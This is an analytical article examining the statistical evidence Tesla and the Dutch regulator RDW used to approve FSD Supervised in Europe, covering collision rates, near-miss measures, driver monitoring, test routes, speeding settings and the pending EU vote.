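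Tesla's study of lane changes has a better control group, made up of Hardware 4 cars whose owners have also enabled FSD, but its results are hard to believe. Cars using FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, compared with 528 in 106 million for manual driving. That rate is 99% lower, whereas FSD's rate of minor collisions on highways as a whole was only 52% lower. Drivers may often take over when a lane change goes wrong, and a collision that follows could be counted as manual driving unless Tesla applied the five-second rule here too. Tesla doesn't report whether it did.

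FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collectors fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, and Tesla attributes the drop to software updates. If updates can change the rate that much, a rate measured with one version is a poor guide to the rate of another.

### American software against European drivers

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than on the same class of road in North America, so a collision rate that looks good in Texas might be ordinary in Germany. Tesla therefore compares FSD in North America with manual driving in Europe.

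| Road | FSD, North America | Manual, Europe | IRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.117 | 1.00 | 0.83–1.21 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.252 | 0.57 | 0.39–0.84 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.454 | 0.84 | 0.72–1.00 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.96 | 0.72–1.29 |

For the same mix of roads, FSD's overall collision rate is about 12% below the European manual rate (interval roughly 2% to 21%), so most of the 49% advantage disappears. FSD does somewhat better on minor collisions, with ratios of 0.71 to 0.87.

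Tesla overstates these results in its summary. It says FSD outperforms European manual driving on every class of road, but its table gives a highway ratio just above 1. It also says six of the eight comparisons for major collisions, including those with older cars, are statistically significant, but the table shows five.

Whether FSD would keep its American advantage in Europe depends on why European collision rates are lower. If safer roads and more careful drivers would reduce FSD's collisions as much as everyone else's, the software could keep its full advantage. But if it performs worse around trams, with unfamiliar signs or on streets full of cyclists, its European rate could be higher than its American one, and a 12% margin could easily disappear. The comparison can't show which would happen because it includes no collision data for FSD in Europe.

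When RDW approved FSD in April 2026, it wrote that the American and European versions are "NOT comparable". That could answer one objection from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks why European countries should adopt a system that American authorities are investigating for running red lights and failing to warn drivers. But if the versions differ too much for those investigations to count against European approval, the American collision rates can't be used to support it either.

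### Near-misses in Europe

Tesla's employees had driven FSD too little in Europe to produce a useful collision rate. Tesla therefore used surrogate measures, which count events that are more frequent than collisions and may indicate danger. Some of these measures are available for both continents, so they allow a direct test of whether FSD's advantage over manual driving in America transfers to Europe. The table shows the ratio of FSD's rate to the manual driving rate for these measures.

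| Event | Road | North America | Europe | FSD events in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Highway | 0.27 | 0.08 | 4 |
| | Arterial | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1 |
| | Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.30 | 27 |
| | Local access | 0.16 | 1.05 | 37 |
| Hard braking | All but highways | 0.19 | 0.31 | 635 |
| Hard cornering | All but highways | 0.45 | 0.28 | 39,693 |

FSD's advantage was at least as large on European highways and arterials as in North America, but it disappeared on local roads. Emergency braking activated there 683 times per million miles with FSD and 654 times with manual driving. If the North American ratio had held, the test cars would have had about 6 activations on local roads instead of 37.

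Tesla attributes this gap partly to the small mileage (54,000 miles) and the mix of software versions. Its 95% interval for the European rate is 481 to 941 activations per million miles, far above the 107 that the North American ratio implies. The activations came in clusters, so the true uncertainty is greater, but chance is still unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The test drivers may explain more of it. Tesla trains them to intervene as little as possible, so emergency braking may have activated where an American owner would already have braked. If so, some of FSD's good record in North America is due to the owners, and drivers elsewhere would have to be equally alert to match that record.

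Tesla's overview gives the reduction in emergency braking in Europe as 77% to 97%, but the regression for urban collectors shows 70%. The overview also omits local roads, which the detailed section mentions.

Tesla also counts honking and the use of indicators. The researchers Reuters consulted called these poor measures of crash danger. FSD cannot sound the horn, so a lower rate of honking shows only that the person supervising it honks less. The researchers considered hard braking a better measure, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established.

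### Whether drivers keep watching

FSD's safety depends on drivers noticing its mistakes, and three of the exemptions would reduce the checks on whether they are paying attention. Over two months in North America, 13 million of FSD's lane changes (2.5%) came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. Tesla takes this low share as evidence that drivers are attentive. It doesn't say how often those lane changes ended in a collision, which is the figure most relevant to its request to let FSD change lanes after such a warning.

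Tesla also tracked where its European test drivers looked in the five seconds before changing lanes. With FSD on, 92.4% checked a mirror, window or screen before moving left, compared with 90.7% when driving manually. For moves to the right, the shares were 91.8% and 81.4%. These drivers were employees whose job was to watch the system, so the result may not hold for an owner who has used it for a year. Tesla says that it got consistent results in demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers, and that it sent those results to regulators in a separate document.

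The fatigue study covers ordinary American highway driving. Tesla's monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 without it, a ratio of 0.33. Supervising may well be less tiring than driving, but tiredness might also affect whether drivers choose to use FSD. If the detector relies partly on how someone steers, it will also miss signs of fatigue while the software is steering.

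### A million miles without a collision

Tesla's headline evidence for Europe is that FSD caused no major or minor collisions in 793,000 miles of testing across eight countries, but the detailed section gives a total of 993,940 miles.

A record of no major collisions in 793,000 miles is weak evidence that a car is safer than the American average. Tesla estimates that average at one major collision every 699,000 miles, dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes serious enough for at least one car to need towing. At that rate, 793,000 miles would bring an average of 793 / 699 = 1.13 major collisions, and the chance of having none would be e^−1.13, or 32%.

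The American average is also far too easy a standard. As Koopman points out, it includes collisions in which a vehicle was towed but its airbags did not fire, while Tesla's count of major collisions leaves these out. European owners driving their Teslas manually have about one major collision every 4 million miles on the test fleet's mix of roads.

| Comparison | Miles | Expected collisions | Chance of none |
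|---|---|---|---|
| American average, major | 793,000 | 1.13 | 32% |
| European Tesla owners, major | 993,940 | 0.25 | 78% |
| European Tesla owners, major and minor | 993,940 | 1.04 | 35% |

The test could have recorded no major collisions even if FSD's rate of them was several times that of European owners. Tesla would have needed about 12 million miles without a major collision to be 95% confident that FSD's rate was no higher than the owners'.

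Another problem is that the drivers were trained staff who could take over at any moment. According to Tesla's own data, trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles manually in Europe to collect training data, and they had no collisions either. Ordinary European owners would have had about 2.3 major or minor collisions over that distance. Because neither group had a collision, the data don't show whether FSD made these drivers safer or less safe. The researchers consulted by Reuters raised concerns about both the small sample and the use of professional drivers. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about its research.

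### What the fixed routes add

The fixed-route tests measure behaviour that a collision count cannot show. Tesla chose difficult routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome and drove them 611 times between June and November 2025. It scored each encounter with a traffic light, roundabout, crossing or similar feature as a separate test, which FSD passed if the safety driver did not need to intervene. Tesla had not trained FSD on these routes, so the tests are a form of external validation. It published the failures as well as the passes.

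| Feature | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

The 99% pass rate amounts to about one failure every 10 km, because the tests were close together and the runs covered only about 23,000 km in total. A single intervention might count as several failures, for example at an intersection with a traffic light and a crossing. Tesla also leaves out interventions that happened between the chosen features.

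Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests, which by its definition means that the safety driver never had to step in to keep the car safe or stop it breaking a traffic law. This shows that FSD and a trained driver handled the routes safely together, but not what would have happened with a slower or less attentive driver.

FSD's performance also varied between cities. In one city's daytime runs, it failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, while in two others it failed none. FSD could therefore have a high overall pass rate in Europe but still regularly get a rule or type of sign wrong in a particular country. Tesla's confidence intervals are too narrow to reflect this variation, because they were calculated as if repeated passes through the same junction were independent tests.

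### Speeding

The last study concerns the request to exceed speed limits. Tesla examined 708 moments in Europe when FSD was driving above the limit it had detected and other vehicles were nearby. After removing the slowest cases, Tesla found that in 98% of the remaining 680, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. The study does not show that keeping pace with other cars is as safe as obeying the limit.

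A separate setting let drivers choose how far FSD could exceed the speed limit, up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. In September 2026, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject two of the speed functions. The same month, a Belgian safety group found that FSD frequently exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal (Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026)).

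*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. These changes respond to objections about the system's design and required no new collision data.

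### What the Dutch regulator relied on

RDW says it tested FSD Supervised itself rather than simply accepting Tesla's figures. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also checked how Tesla collected its data and reviewed the statistical analysis. It says it compared FSD test cars driven in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked FSD, using 1.8 million km of FSD data.

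This answers the charge that RDW relied on American statistics or on Tesla's word alone, but not the researchers' point about sample size, because 1.8 million km is only about 1.1 million miles. RDW must therefore have based its conclusion mainly on its own tests, surrogate measures and its view of how well the car monitors the driver. It has not published the detailed results, citing commercially sensitive information from manufacturers.

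Within a week of the approval, ETSC asked RDW for the evidence behind its statement that FSD makes "a positive contribution" to road safety when drivers use it correctly. ETSC argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of system beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in the EU. RDW has since worded its claim more cautiously. In April, it called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, and in June it described FSD as "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires, but RDW has not published a comparison of collision rates to support either claim.

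Critics also question how independent the review was. Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. Five vehicle-regulation experts who read the emails for Reuters had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and does not affect its independence. An earlier Reuters review had found that Tesla gave Swedish and Dutch regulators safety figures that researchers considered misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

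Outsiders can check little of this evidence. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch file is closed to the public and that Tesla blacked out its explanations in American reports on two fatal crashes. In both crashes, a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on.

The best evidence on European collisions may now come from Dutch customers. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) in the Netherlands since the approval, and RDW reported no "relevant incidents". That is about 15 times the distance in Tesla's European tests, and ordinary owners were at the wheel. At the average rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe, these cars would have had about four major collisions over that distance, with only a 1% to 2% chance of none.

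If RDW meant that there were no major collisions at all, this is much stronger evidence than the test fleet's clean record. But RDW does not define a relevant incident or say whether FSD was on for all of those miles. It has required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, so it could resolve this by publishing the number of major collisions and the miles driven with FSD on.

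### National recognitions and the EU vote

The Dutch authority RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Lithuania was the first country to recognise it, followed by Estonia, as ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reported in May. Belgium and Denmark had also recognised it by 12 June. Unlike the Netherlands, these four countries could have learned little from local data, because Tesla had not yet sold the system there, and Lithuania and Estonia are not among the eight countries where Tesla lists its test mileage.

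*Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that Italy's support in November brought the number of member states backing Tesla to 12 of 27. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

The number of recognitions does not reliably predict the vote. Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, said on 6 October that it would back EU approval if the system had a 10% speed margin and a new name, and Tesla has since made both changes (Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). Sweden may be harder to persuade. A spokesperson for its transport administration expected the country to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*),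 and the November change only reduced the permitted margin.

The committee of member states has discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and the draft agenda includes a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). In early December, the European Commission was still asking for safety changes before approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*), but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected approval that month (EconoTimes, *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*, 2026).

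A vote in favour would make the approval valid in all 27 member states. According to Tesla's country figures, 72% of its European test miles were driven in six of them: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Finland. The other 21 had at most 182,000 test miles in total.
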